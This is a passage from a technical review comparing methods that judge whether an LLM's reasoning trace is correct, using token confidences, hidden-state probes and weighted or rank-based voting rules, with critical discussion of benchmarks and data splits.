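NeuralConf also passes the confidences of up to the last 2,048 tokens in a trace through convolutions and residual blocks. Its input does not include the question, the text or any hidden states. Its experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest of the three models tested with Chronos, on questions from GSM8K, MATH, and science and mathematics subjects in MMLU. Each of these three sets supplied 1,200 questions, with 128 traces per question. Each set was split into 600 questions for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing, and all traces for a question stayed in the same part.

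*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* varied the network's input to find where in the trace the signal lies. Lengthening the input from the last 4 tokens to the last 2,048 generally raised the AUROC on all three collections. The gain could come from having more tokens or from including particular parts of the trace, so a second experiment moved a fixed 64-token window along the trace. Windows nearer the end generally separated correct from incorrect traces better. The final tokens also generally did better than the same number of opening tokens.

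*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* found the same pattern using simple averages instead of a trained network. In comparisons between traces for the same question, a short stretch from the end was more informative than one from the beginning, which was close to chance.

One possible reason is how developers train reasoning models. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* analyses GRPO, a common method that samples G answers to a question and reinforces the k correct ones. Every token of a correct trace gets the same boost, √((G − k)/k), or 1.73 if two of eight answers are correct. All k correct traces end in the same answer, so the answer's tokens receive k boosts. If the traces divide equally among M valid approaches before reaching that answer, the tokens of each approach receive only k/M boosts. Training therefore strengthens the ending M times as much as the body. The analysis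 assumes that wrong answers are more scattered than correct ones, so training does not concentrate its effect on the endings of wrong traces to the same degree.

This account is incomplete at best. The paper's tests exclude Qwen3 models because their training controls entropy, which, according to the paper, disrupts the pattern. Yet Chronos's largest gain was on a Qwen3 model. Either the pattern survives that training or a trained scorer uses a different one.

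### What NeuralConf adds to a vote

NeuralConf keeps every trace and weights its vote in proportion to its score. The accuracies below are averages over five training runs of the scorer, and the last column gives each gain as a number of test questions.

| Collection | Majority vote | NeuralConf | Gain, in questions out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9333 | 0.9407 | 2.2 |
| MATH | 0.9467 | 0.9493 | 0.8 |
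| MMLU subjects | 0.8167 | 0.8240 | 2.2 |

A fourth collection, ReClor, provides a case where the trajectory carries little information. Its multiple-choice questions test logical reasoning about short passages, with wrong options written to tempt the reader. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, NeuralConf's AUROC was only modestly above chance, however much of the tail it received. With a 7-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was substantially higher and nearly constant across input lengths. The mean confidence of the tail came close to NeuralConf's AUROC there only when the tail was long.

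*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* explains the weak result by noting that a coherent trace can still end in the wrong option. Many wrong traces could also end in the same tempting option, which would weaken the contrast that the GRPO argument relies on. Neither explanation accounts for why the larger model's traces were easier to judge. Perhaps the smaller model was often guessing, so its confidence depended more on the wording than on the logic.

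### Whether the order of the values matters

Chronos and NeuralConf both assume that the sequence contains information that its average loses. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) test this most directly in *HALT*, where they train detectors for false statements and faulty reasoning. They ran labelled responses through Llama 3.1-8B and recorded the top 20 log-probabilities at every token. A recurrent network, which processes the tokens in order, reached a macro-F1 of 0.670, on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights performance on good and bad responses equally. The best classifier given only summary statistics of the same signals reached 0.430. Response length did not explain the gap, since it predicted the labels with an AUROC of only 0.56.

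The advantage does not appear everywhere. For generated computer programs, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found no consistent gain from a recurrent network that read the hidden states of a whole sequence over classifiers that read a single token's hidden state. A hidden state holds much more information than a token's confidence, so a single one may already contain what a scorer would otherwise have to gather from confidences across the whole trace.

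### Using a scorer on another model's traces

To test whether a scorer works on a model it wasn't trained on, Zhang and colleagues trained one copy of Chronos on traces from DeepSeek-1.5B and another on traces from Qwen3-4B, then used each to score the other model's traces. Each did slightly worse than the copy trained on that model, but the Qwen3-4B copy still clearly beat a majority vote on DeepSeek-1.5B's traces. The researchers conclude that a trained Chronos can be used with different models without retraining.

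Shapiro and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about their own detector. When they applied the version trained on Llama's log-probabilities to Qwen 2.5-7B's, its score fell from 0.670 to 0.540. The version trained on Qwen's fell from 0.627 to 0.51 when applied to Llama's. Random guessing in proportion to the class sizes scores 0.507.

Two differences could reconcile these results. DeepSeek-1.5B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further, so Chronos moved between related models, while HALT moved between families. The measures also differ. Macro-F1 depends on a fixed threshold, which ends up in the wrong place if one model is generally more confident than another and all the scores shift. Such a shift doesn't change the ranking of candidates for one question. Still, one pair of related models is weak evidence that a scorer can work on any model. Shapiro and colleagues estimate that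 retraining their scorer takes minutes on a single GPU, so anyone with labelled traces from their own model has little reason to use one trained on another model.

### Why the gains differ so much

Chronos gained 13.8 points over a majority vote in its best case, while NeuralConf gained 0.7. Much of the difference comes from how hard the questions were. On GSM8K and MATH, the majority vote was already right at least 93% of the time, so a perfect scorer could add at most 5 to 7 points. On HMMT with DeepSeek-1.5B, the majority vote was wrong on 83% of the problems.

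The two scorers are much closer when compared by the share of the majority vote's errors that each removed, which is a fairer measure. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model that both studies used, Chronos removed 11% of the errors on AIME, 14% on HMMT and 8% on the science questions. NeuralConf removed 11% on GSM8K, 5% on MATH and 4% on MMLU. Chronos's best result, 35% of the errors on HMMT, was with Qwen3-4B, which NeuralConf's experiments did not include.

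Room for improvement cannot fully explain the difference in gains, because NeuralConf gained less than one point on MMLU, where the majority vote left 18 points to gain. Filtering may explain some of the difference. Chronos counts the votes of only 12 of the 128 candidates, so a well-scored minority can overturn a large majority. NeuralConf counts all 128, so a large group of low-scoring traces can still outweigh a small group of high-scoring ones.

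However, filtering is risky when the score is weak. In the NeuralConf experiments, keeping only the top 10% of traces by mean tail confidence lowered accuracy on MMLU from 81.7% to 74.7%. Separating the scorer's effect from the filter's would require running each scorer with the other's voting rule.

Chance could also affect these results, because each Chronos benchmark has only 30 questions and one question is worth 3.3 points. The gain of 13.8 points on HMMT amounts to about four questions. If only four answers had changed, and each had been equally likely to improve or worsen, all four would have improved one time in 16. Zhang and colleagues repeated every test 16 times, but they used the same questions and drew each new set of 128 traces from the same pool of 512. Repeating the tests this way averages out luck in sampling the traces, but it doesn't show how the result would change with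 30 different problems.

The consistency across Chronos's nine rows is only somewhat reassuring, because all three models answered the same 90 questions. NeuralConf's test sets are ten times as large, so its estimates are steadier, but its gains are small, averaging less than one question on MATH. The five training runs vary the scorer but use the same questions, so they do not establish whether that gain is real.

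### How the two studies split their training data

Zhang and colleagues appear to have split their AIME data by trace rather than by problem. They sampled 32 traces per problem and assigned them at random to training, validation and test sets in the ratio 8:1:1. About 26 of every 32 traces went into the training set, so nearly every held-out trace comes from a problem that also has traces in the training set.

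*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes how splitting the data by trace can inflate results. Its dataset held a first attempt and a retry for each question, so a split by trace could put one in the training set and the other in the test set. A classifier could then recognise the question instead of using the trace, and its results were inflated until the data was split by question. The inflation came from a feature based on the question's words, which Chronos never receives. But a question can also affect the confidence trajectory in a recognisable way, for instance if the model writes the same unusual expression at the end of every attempt at it.

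The leak does not affect Chronos's main results, because the 2025 contests and the science questions are not among the AIME problems from 2000 to 2023. It does affect the held-out AUROC that Zhang and colleagues used to choose the filter lengths and other settings. They may have picked settings that help the scorer recognise familiar problems, which would more likely have lowered the final accuracies than raised them.

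NeuralConf splits its training and test data by question, so a scorer can't do better on the test by memorising particular questions. It can still do better by recognising easy ones, which may also have raised STEP's AUROCs. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) also split their data by problem in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They point out that difficulty, trace length and the form of the answer all help to predict whether a trace is correct.

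The loss used for both scorers strongly rewards this shortcut, because it pools traces from all questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* found that 99% of the pairs of one correct and one wrong trace in its data combined traces from different questions. The average gap between the log-probabilities of the most likely and the twentieth most likely token had an AUROC of 0.80 over all pairs, but 0.58 over pairs from the same question. The same shortcut could explain why NeuralConf's AUROC was clearly better than that of the fixed formulas while its votes hardly improved.

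## Scoring traces from hidden states

Chronos and NeuralConf receive one number per token, but the model computes thousands more numbers while predicting each token. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, has 28 layers, and each produces a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, for a total of about 57,000 per token.

The model calculates the next-token distribution from the last layer's hidden state alone, and a score such as token confidence reduces that distribution to a single number. The distribution also covers only the next token, so two continuations of the car problem may be equally likely at some point even though one leads to 48 km/h and the other to 50. The hidden states might contain more, such as an intermediate result or a tendency towards an approach that affects the text only much later.

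The hidden states at one layer form a path from token to token through a space of 2,048 dimensions, and the hidden states for one token form another path from the first layer to the last. Some scorers apply a fixed formula to these paths. Others use a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input.

### Latent-Trajectory signals

Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, use three formulas. They cut a trace into N segments of 500 tokens and average the hidden states in each segment, separately for each layer. Call the average for segment n at one layer hₙ. The total movement is u = h_N − h₁, and the movement between neighbouring segments is vₙ = hₙ − hₙ₋₁. The three signals at that layer are:

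Net Change = ‖u‖ / N

Cumulative Change = Σ ‖vₙ‖

Aligned Change = the mean of cos(vₙ, u)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of the vector u. The cosine is 1 if two movements have the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Averaging over the layers gives one number per signal.

Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions. A direct trace has segment averages of (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4). A wandering trace has the same three averages, followed by a fourth at (0, 4).

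| Signal | Direct trace | Wandering trace |
|---|---|---|
| Net Change | 5/3 = 1.67 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Cumulative Change | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 |
| Aligned Change | (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.7 | (0 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.33 |

Correct traces tended to resemble the direct one, with higher Net and Aligned Change and lower Cumulative Change.

However, all three signals can favour short traces. Suppose every movement between segments has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. A trace of 10 segments then has a Net Change of 0.30, a Cumulative Change of 9 and an Aligned Change of 0.33. A trace of 37 segments has values of 0.16, 36 and 0.17. The longer trace looks worse on every signal, although it moves in the same way. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports a similar effect of length in real hidden states and recommends correcting for it before interpreting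 such statistics.

Vilas and colleagues tested three reasoning models on GPQA science questions, AIME problems and route-planning problems, with five traces per question. The mean AUROCs were 0.71 for Net Change, 0.74 for Cumulative Change and 0.73 for Aligned Change. Perplexity scored 0.49, entropy 0.44, and the gap between the raw scores of the two most likely tokens 0.59.

The token-probability measures were at a disadvantage because each came from one token, the first after the words "Final Answer:", while the scorers in earlier sections use thousands. Entropy falls as a model becomes more certain, so an AUROC below 0.5 means that it works in the expected direction. The researchers reversed the sign of Cumulative Change for this reason, but apparently not that of entropy. With its sign reversed, entropy would still be weak on average, at 0.56, but it would reach 0.77 on the science questions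 with Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, above all three hidden-state signals.

Vilas and colleagues choose an answer by generating traces one at a time and accepting the first whose signal passes a threshold. If none of five traces passes, they take a majority vote. The table gives the results for Cumulative Change.

| Model | Task | Majority vote of 5 | Shortest of 5 | Cumulative Change | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
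| DeepSeek-14B | GPQA | 59.9% | 60.9% | 62.1% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-14B | AIME25 | 56.7% | 50.0% | 58.7% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-14B | Routes | 27.5% | 28.8% | 30.9% | 66% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | GPQA | 70.2% | 69.2% | 69.6% | 19% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | AIME25 | 80.0% | 70.0% | 81.0% | 32% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | Routes | 41.3% | 38.8% | 44.4% | 42% |
| Qwen3-14B | GPQA | 64.0% | 64.5% | 63.3% | 41% |
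| Qwen3-14B | AIME25 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 84.1% | 43% |
| Qwen3-14B | Routes | 36.3% | 30.6% | 36.3% | 66% |

Across all the signals tested, accuracy rose by 2.6 points on average and token use fell by 48%. The drop in token use is the more convincing result. The largest accuracy gain, 14.1 points, came on AIME problems where just taking the shortest trace raised accuracy by 10 points. But length can't be the whole explanation, because on the same problems taking the shortest trace lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 6.7 points, while selecting by Cumulative Change raised it by 2.0.

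The AIME gains were also measured on very few problems. The formulas need no training, but setting the thresholds requires known answers, so Vilas and colleagues set aside 30% of the questions for calibration. That leaves 21 AIME problems for each test. The majority-vote percentages are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that they cover all 30 problems, so the two methods may not have been tested on exactly the same questions.

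A second experiment tested stopping weak traces early. After 2,000 tokens, a classifier trained on the signals chose one of five traces to finish, and the program abandoned the rest. This saved 49% to 72% of the tokens and beat a majority vote of five in seven of the nine combinations. Early token confidence did badly in Fu and colleagues' tests, but those tests used different models and voting rules, so the results don't show which signal is better early on.

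### Movement between tokens and between layers

Averaging over 500 tokens and every layer may hide brief changes. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) therefore measures changes in hidden states token by token. It defines time change as the distance between the hidden states of neighbouring tokens at the same layer, and layer change as the distance between the hidden states of the same token at neighbouring layers.

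In Qwen3-0.6B, a reasoning model, time change and layer change were both generally larger in correct traces than in incorrect ones. The difference in time change was greatest near the end of the trace and spread over many of the higher layers, while the difference in layer change was concentrated in a few. The differences were small in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model.

Their score, StALT, is the average time change per token, weighted towards the layers with the largest layer change:

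StALT = mean over tokens t of Σₗ W[t, l] · ‖h[t, l] − h[t−1, l]‖

The weights W at each token sum to one, and a single layer seems to receive nearly all the weight. With Qwen3-1.7B on MATH problems, the AUROC is 0.777 using either the standard formula or only the layer with the largest change, and 0.725 using equal weights.

Correct traces score high on StALT but low on Cumulative Change. These results are compatible because StALT is an average per token and Cumulative Change is a total, so a short trace can move a long way at each token and still cover less distance overall. Averaging over segments also removes much of the token-to-token movement that StALT measures.

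Furuya and Tanimura compared StALT with simpler signals on seven models. These are some of the AUROCs, with shorter traces and lower entropy counting as better. STEM and non-STEM are groups of subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and non-STEM includes history, law and psychology.

| Model | Questions | StALT | Entropy | Trace length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
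| Qwen3-8B | STEM | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | Non-STEM | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MATH | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | STEM | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Non-STEM | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | STEM | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Non-STEM | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

StALT's advantage is mostly confined to Qwen3 models on technical questions. With GPT-OSS-20B, another reasoning model, counting tokens works better on every benchmark. StALT captures more than length, at least for Qwen3-4B, where it separated correct from incorrect MATH traces of similar length.

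StALT also depends on how the model reaches an answer. When Furuya and Tanimura put worked solutions in the prompt, the score fell for both correct and incorrect traces, although accuracy rose. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on solutions to the test problems also lowered the score and slightly raised accuracy. A threshold chosen for one prompt or model version may therefore be wrong for another prompt or version.

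### What this means for factual questions

A factual question may need little computation beyond retrieving a name, so the amount of movement is less informative. On the non-STEM subjects, the gap in movement between correct and incorrect traces shrank, and for Qwen3-8B, entropy did as well as StALT. If two traces name different UN secretaries-general, greater movement in one is only weak evidence that it is right.

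*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tests a trained linear probe on factual questions, including trivia. The probe separates questions the model can answer from those it can't, but it is much weaker at ranking answers to the same question. Its within-question AUROC was 0.650 for a Qwen model and 0.637 for a Ministral model, no better than counting how often each answer appeared. Choosing the trace with the highest probe score was about as accurate as a majority vote, whichever layer the probe used.

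### Comparing traces of the same question

Training a probe on traces pooled from many questions encourages this weakness, because the probe can score well by recognising easy questions, as in Chronos and NeuralConf. If a probe can predict the outcome very early in a trace, that is a warning sign of this shortcut. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) predicted the outcome from the shape of the hidden-state path over the first 64 tokens, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.88. Little reasoning has taken place by then, so the signal probably comes largely from the question. The study had only three responses per question, and for most questions all three were right or all three were wrong, so it could hardly test ranking within a question.

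In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on hidden states taken 15% of the way through a trace, using four models and three benchmarks. Across questions, the average AUROC was 0.68 on GSM8K, 0.66 on MATH and 0.72 on a set of logic puzzles. Among traces for the same question, it fell to 0.55, 0.51 and 0.52.

They also cut GSM8K traces short, added "The answer is" and sampled 128 completions from each. When the cut came near the start of a trace, almost none of the completions were correct, yet a probe could already predict whether the full trace would succeed, evidently from something other than the answer.

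Their alternative, PAIR, compares only traces of the same question:

1. The model writes 32 traces for each question, and a program marks each one correct or incorrect.
2. The program finds the boundaries between reasoning steps from markers such as "Step 2" or "Next", and averages the hidden states of the last four tokens before each boundary.
3. It assigns the steps to K phases by their relative position, where K is the most common number of steps. With K = 5, the steps of a three-step trace go to phases 1, 3 and 5.
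4. For each phase, it pairs hidden states from correct and incorrect traces of the same question, and trains a linear scorer to give the correct one the higher score.

The loss is −Σ log σ(s(h⁺) − s(h⁻)), where h⁺ comes from the correct trace, h⁻ from the incorrect one, s is the score and σ is the sigmoid function. To see why this removes the effect of question difficulty, suppose each hidden state is the sum of a part q that depends on the question and a part p that depends on the path. With a linear score w·h, the difference in scores is w·(q + p⁺) − w·(q + p⁻), or w·(p⁺ − p⁻). The question's part cancels, so it does not affect the loss.

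PAIR's within-question AUROCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.94, and it matched or beat four ordinary probes in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, choosing its top-scoring trace out of 32 gave 87.3% accuracy, against 85.3% for the best ordinary probe. Better ranking did not always improve accuracy. With Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, PAIR's AUROC was 0.91 and the next best probe's was 0.68, but choosing an answer with either gave 80.7% accuracy.

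Part of PAIR's advantage may come from more data, since it trained on 32 traces per question and the ordinary probes trained on one. Because He and colleagues report no results for token-probability scores or majority voting on these benchmarks, a reader can't tell whether PAIR improves on either.

Comparing responses to the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but a probe can still rely on other shortcuts. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run the same layers several times per token. It uses 237 pairs of responses, each with one correct and one incorrect response to the same question. In 78% of the pairs, the correct response stated its final answer later. A probe on the hidden states of 48 tokens picked the correct response in 71% of the pairs, while a simple classifier that used only the words of those tokens picked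 it in 76%. The probe may therefore have detected little beyond what was visible in the text.

### Changing the hidden states

A probe's score could correlate with correctness without being related to what causes it. To test this, He and colleagues added a small vector to the hidden states during generation whenever the score for the current phase was low. The vector pointed in the direction that PAIR had learned for that phase.

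| Llama-3.1-8B on | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong traces corrected | Correct traces spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 84.6% | 38.7% | 3.3% |
| MATH | 42.0% | 47.3% | 12.6% | 4.7% |
| Logic puzzles | 74.6% | 76.0% | 57.8% | 17.9% |

The GSM8K result is good evidence that the directions influence the outcome, but the logic puzzle result is less clear. Since most answers were already correct, the corrections added about 15 points and the spoiled traces took away about 13. Random disturbance might also produce many changes in both directions, and the comparison does not include a random vector of the same size.

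The steering test also provides little evidence about the scorer that PAIR uses to choose answers. The scorer uses the final phase, where correct and incorrect traces are easiest to tell apart. Steering had most of its effect in the first phase and changed no answers on GSM8K or MATH in the fifth. A late hidden state may simply reflect how the reasoning went and come too late to affect it.

### The long-run value of a token

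Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, narrowed the comparison further by varying only one token. They took mathematics problems that a model solved in two to six of eight attempts, and stopped one trace per problem at a point where the next token was uncertain. They tried every next token with a probability of at least 1% and sampled 128 continuations from each. A token's value is the share of its continuations that reach the right answer. Its relative value is that share minus the average for the tokens tried at the same point.

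For Qwen3-1.7B, this took 347,520 continuations over 500 problems. The best and worst tokens at a point differed by 7.3 percentage points on average, so one token usually has a small effect. The next test was whether linear probes could predict relative value from the model's internal vectors at the new token, before the model wrote anything further.

| Model | Best probe, AUROC | Token log-probability, AUROC |
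|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.587 | 0.509 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.620 | 0.482 |
| DeepSeek-8B (Llama) | 0.623 | 0.509 |

These AUROCs compare tokens at the same point in a trace. For Qwen3-1.7B, they cover only the 729 pairs whose values differed by at least 8 points. The probes are weak, and each figure is inflated because it is the best of many combinations of layer and probe size. But probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 0.50, so the signal appears to be real. At these uncertain points, the model's internal vectors contain some information about the eventual outcome that the token's probability does not. Where the model was less uncertain, log-probability did better, at 0.549.

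Yang and colleagues also let a probe choose tokens during generation, at up to 64 uncertain points per trace. On 100 problems not used to train the probe, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 54.5%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.6 to 8.3 points. Choosing at random among the same plausible tokens gave 51.8%, and the confidence interval for the probe's advantage over random choice includes zero. They did not use the probe to rank finished traces, and signals about single tokens might not combine into a useful score for a trace of thousands of tokens.

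### Reasoning energy

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Does It Think?*, score whole reasoning steps by how much the model reorganises them between layers. At each layer, they build a table of the similarities between every pair of tokens in a step. They compare the tables of neighbouring layers with a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 if the pattern of similarities is unchanged. The energy of a step is the total change:

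E = Σ (1 − CKA between layers l and l + 1)

A step with 27 transitions, each with a CKA of 0.9, has an energy of 2.7. Incorrect traces tended to have lower energy at certain kinds of step, such as the last steps of Phi-4-mini's GSM8K solutions. This fits the finding that correct traces move more, although the studies measure different kinds of change.

Wei and colleagues predict failure by summarising each trace in 12 numbers, seven about its energy and five about its sequence of step types. They add the token count and train a classifier on labelled traces. They tested three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on six benchmarks, with up to 800 traces for each pair of model and benchmark.

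Their main measure is F1, which combines the share of flagged traces that are wrong with the share of wrong traces that are flagged. It differs little between methods. With Llama-3.2-3B on MATH, energy scored 0.801 and average log-probability 0.792, but 65.9% of those traces were wrong, so flagging every trace would score 0.794. On HotpotQA, whose questions need several facts, all six methods scored exactly 0.900 with the same model.

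Average precision is more informative because it uses the whole ranking. On the same MATH traces, energy with token count scored 0.760, and token count alone scored 0.728. Adding energy improved on token count alone in 14 of the 18 combinations. Log-probability scored 0.585 and self-certainty 0.548, both below the roughly 0.66 expected from a random ranking. The most likely explanation is that the test treated high confidence as a sign of error. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, the token-probability scores have an average precision of exactly zero, which is impossible when 30% to 41% of the traces are wrong. These results therefore cannot show that energy beats token probabilities.

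### Hidden states or token probabilities

| Method | Token-probability scores tested alongside it | Known answers needed | Use on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-Trajectory | Three, from one answer token | To set thresholds | Same formulas, new thresholds |
| StALT | Entropy, perplexity, maximum probability | None to compute the score | Same formula, uneven results |
| PAIR | None | 32 marked traces per question | New training for each model |
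| Token value | Log-probability and rank of the token | 128 marked continuations per token | New training for each model |
| Reasoning energy | Four, probably with signs reversed | Marked traces | New training for each model |

None of these five studies tests its method against Chronos, NeuralConf, Consilience or the tail mean of token confidence. Their accuracies can't be compared across papers either, because the test conditions differ. Vilas and colleagues chose among at most five traces, while Chronos chose among 128, and the two used different models even on the AIME problems they shared.

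*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* compares the two kinds of signal most directly. Hidden states alone reached an AUROC of 0.683, and log-probabilities combined with features of the question reached 0.681. Adding hidden states to the second set raised its AUROC by about 0.05, so the two seem to overlap only partly. However, these figures all compare traces across questions.

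Token probabilities have a clearer advantage when a scorer trained on one model is applied to another. A confidence trajectory is a list of numbers for any model, so Zhang and colleagues could apply a trained Chronos to another model's traces. A hidden state has 2,048 numbers in Qwen3-1.7B and 4,096 in Qwen3-8B, so a probe trained on one model cannot take the other's hidden states as input. Even when the sizes match, as in Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-8B, the same position in the vector may not represent the same thing. Yang and colleagues found their best probes at different depths in these two models.

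## Turning scores into a final answer

Once every candidate has a score, someone has to choose a rule that turns the scores into one answer. Depending on the rule, the same ten scores can lead to either 48 km/h or 50 km/h.

The simplest rule is best-of-N selection, which returns the answer of the top-scoring trace. It also works when answers can't be compared, as with computer programs. When several traces can reach the same answer, the scores can inform a vote. A weighted vote adds up the scores of the traces that reach each answer, instead of counting the traces. Filtering discards all but the highest-scoring traces before the vote. A program can also filter during generation by stopping a trace as soon as its score is too low to pass the filter, which saves the tokens needed to finish it.

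*Compare to Correct* (2026) covers these votes with a single formula. The support for an answer is a sum over the traces that reach it:

support = Σ hᵢ · sᵢ

Trace i has score sᵢ, and hᵢ is 1 if the filter keeps the trace and 0 if the filter discards it. Setting every h and s to 1 gives a majority vote. Papers set the weights slightly differently, as *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) points out, so two "confidence-weighted" votes may not follow the same rule.

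### One set of scores, two answers

Suppose six traces for the car question end with the answer 50 km/h and score 0.6 each, and four end with 48 km/h and score 0.8 each.

| Rule | Support for 50 | Support for 48 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring trace | None | 0.8 | 48 |
| Majority vote | 6 | 4 | 50 |
| Weighted vote | 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 | 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 | 50 |
| Discard one of the lowest, then weight | 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 | 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 | 48 |
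| Keep the top three, then weight | 0 | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 48 |

The scores separate correct traces from wrong ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, and the weighted vote still returns the wrong answer.

To see why, suppose the leading answer has n₁ votes with a mean score of m₁, and a rival has n₂ votes with a mean score of m₂. Their weighted totals are n₁m₁ and n₂m₂. If all scores are positive, the rival overtakes the leader when

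n₂m₂ > n₁m₁, which is the same as m₂/m₁ > n₁/n₂

A weighted vote changes the result only if the ratio of the minority's mean score to the majority's exceeds the ratio of majority votes to minority votes. In the example, the score ratio is 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, which is below the vote ratio of 6/4, or 1.5. The four correct traces would need a mean score above 0.9 to win.

Raw confidence scores may vary too little to meet this condition often. The code from Fu and colleagues has a default threshold of 17 for token confidence, so typical values are probably around that size. If correct traces averaged 17 and wrong ones 16, the ratio would be 1.06. With 512 traces and two answers, weighting would overturn a wrong majority of 263 to 249, but not one of 264 to 248. A trained scorer can produce scores that differ much more. Chronos gave its two tournament traces scores of 0.897 and 0.012, a ratio of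 about 75.

The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. Subtracting 15 from every score would turn 17 and 16 into 2 and 1. The order of the traces would stay the same, but a correct trace would count twice as much as a wrong one.

### Voting by rank

Kang and colleagues avoid this dependence on the scale by using only the order of the scores. They rank the N traces by self-certainty, with the best at r = 1, and give each trace this many votes:

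v(r) = (N − r + 1)^p

The rule adapts the Borda count, an election method that awards points by rank. With p = 0, every trace gets one vote, as in majority voting. As p grows, the top trace eventually outweighs all the others combined, as in best-of-N selection.

In the car example with p = 1, the four correct traces hold the top four ranks and get 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 = 34 votes. The six wrong ones share 21, so the rule returns 48. With p = 0.3, the wrong traces win by about 8.5 votes to 7.6. Neither result would change if the scores were 0.61 and 0.60, since only their order counts. A rank-based vote can therefore give a lot of weight to differences that are mostly noise.

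Kang and colleagues compared several rules on MATH with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Rule | 8 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring trace | 54.6% | 56.7% |
| Answer with the highest mean score | 46.9% | 32.9% |
| Majority vote | 58.6% | 63.4% |
| Weighted vote | 59.1% | 63.5% |
| Rank-based vote, p = 0.3 | 59.0% | 63.6% |
| Rank-based vote, p = 1.2 | 58.9% | 64.1% |
| Rank-based vote, p = 2 | 57.9% | 60.0% |

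Choosing the answer with the highest mean score did worst, and sampling more candidates made it worse. This is probably because extra samples add rare answers, and one confident trace is enough to give a rare answer the highest mean.

The rank-based vote beat the majority vote by at most 0.7 points, and with p = 2 it did worse. Kang and colleagues suggest p = 0.3 for up to 16 candidates and 1.2 for 32 or more, but they advise tuning p on a few hundred questions from the task. Since the table shows how each p did on the test questions themselves, a user who chose p in advance could expect slightly worse results than those in its best row.

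### Filtering can rescue or overturn a majority

Filtering returned the right answer in the car example because the correct traces had the higher scores. Now suppose six traces divide 240 km by 5 hours and answer 48, each with a score of 0.6, while four use the familiar shortcut and answer 50, each with a score of 0.8. A majority vote and a weighted vote both return 48. Keeping only the top three traces returns 50, which overturns a correct majority. The arithmetic is the same as before, and the scores do not distinguish the two cases.

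Both outcomes occur in DeepConf's results. For each problem, Fu and colleagues drew 512 traces from a pool of 4,096 and applied each rule. They repeated this 64 times and averaged the accuracy. The table shows some of their results with the tail mean as the score. Filtering keeps the top 10% of traces, about 51 of the 512, and then takes a weighted vote.

| Model | Contest | Majority vote | Weighted vote, all traces | Top 10%, then weighted vote |
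|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT25 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME25 | 82.3% | 82.4% | 87.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME25 | 97.0% | 97.4% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT25 | 63.3% | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT25 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME25 | 82.6% | 82.7% | 75.7% |

Each contest has 30 problems, so DeepSeek-8B's gain of 14.3 points on HMMT amounts to about four problems, and GPT-OSS-120B's loss of 4.0 points to about one. The choice of score can make a loss much larger. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on HMMT was only 80.3% with the whole-trace mean instead of the tail mean.

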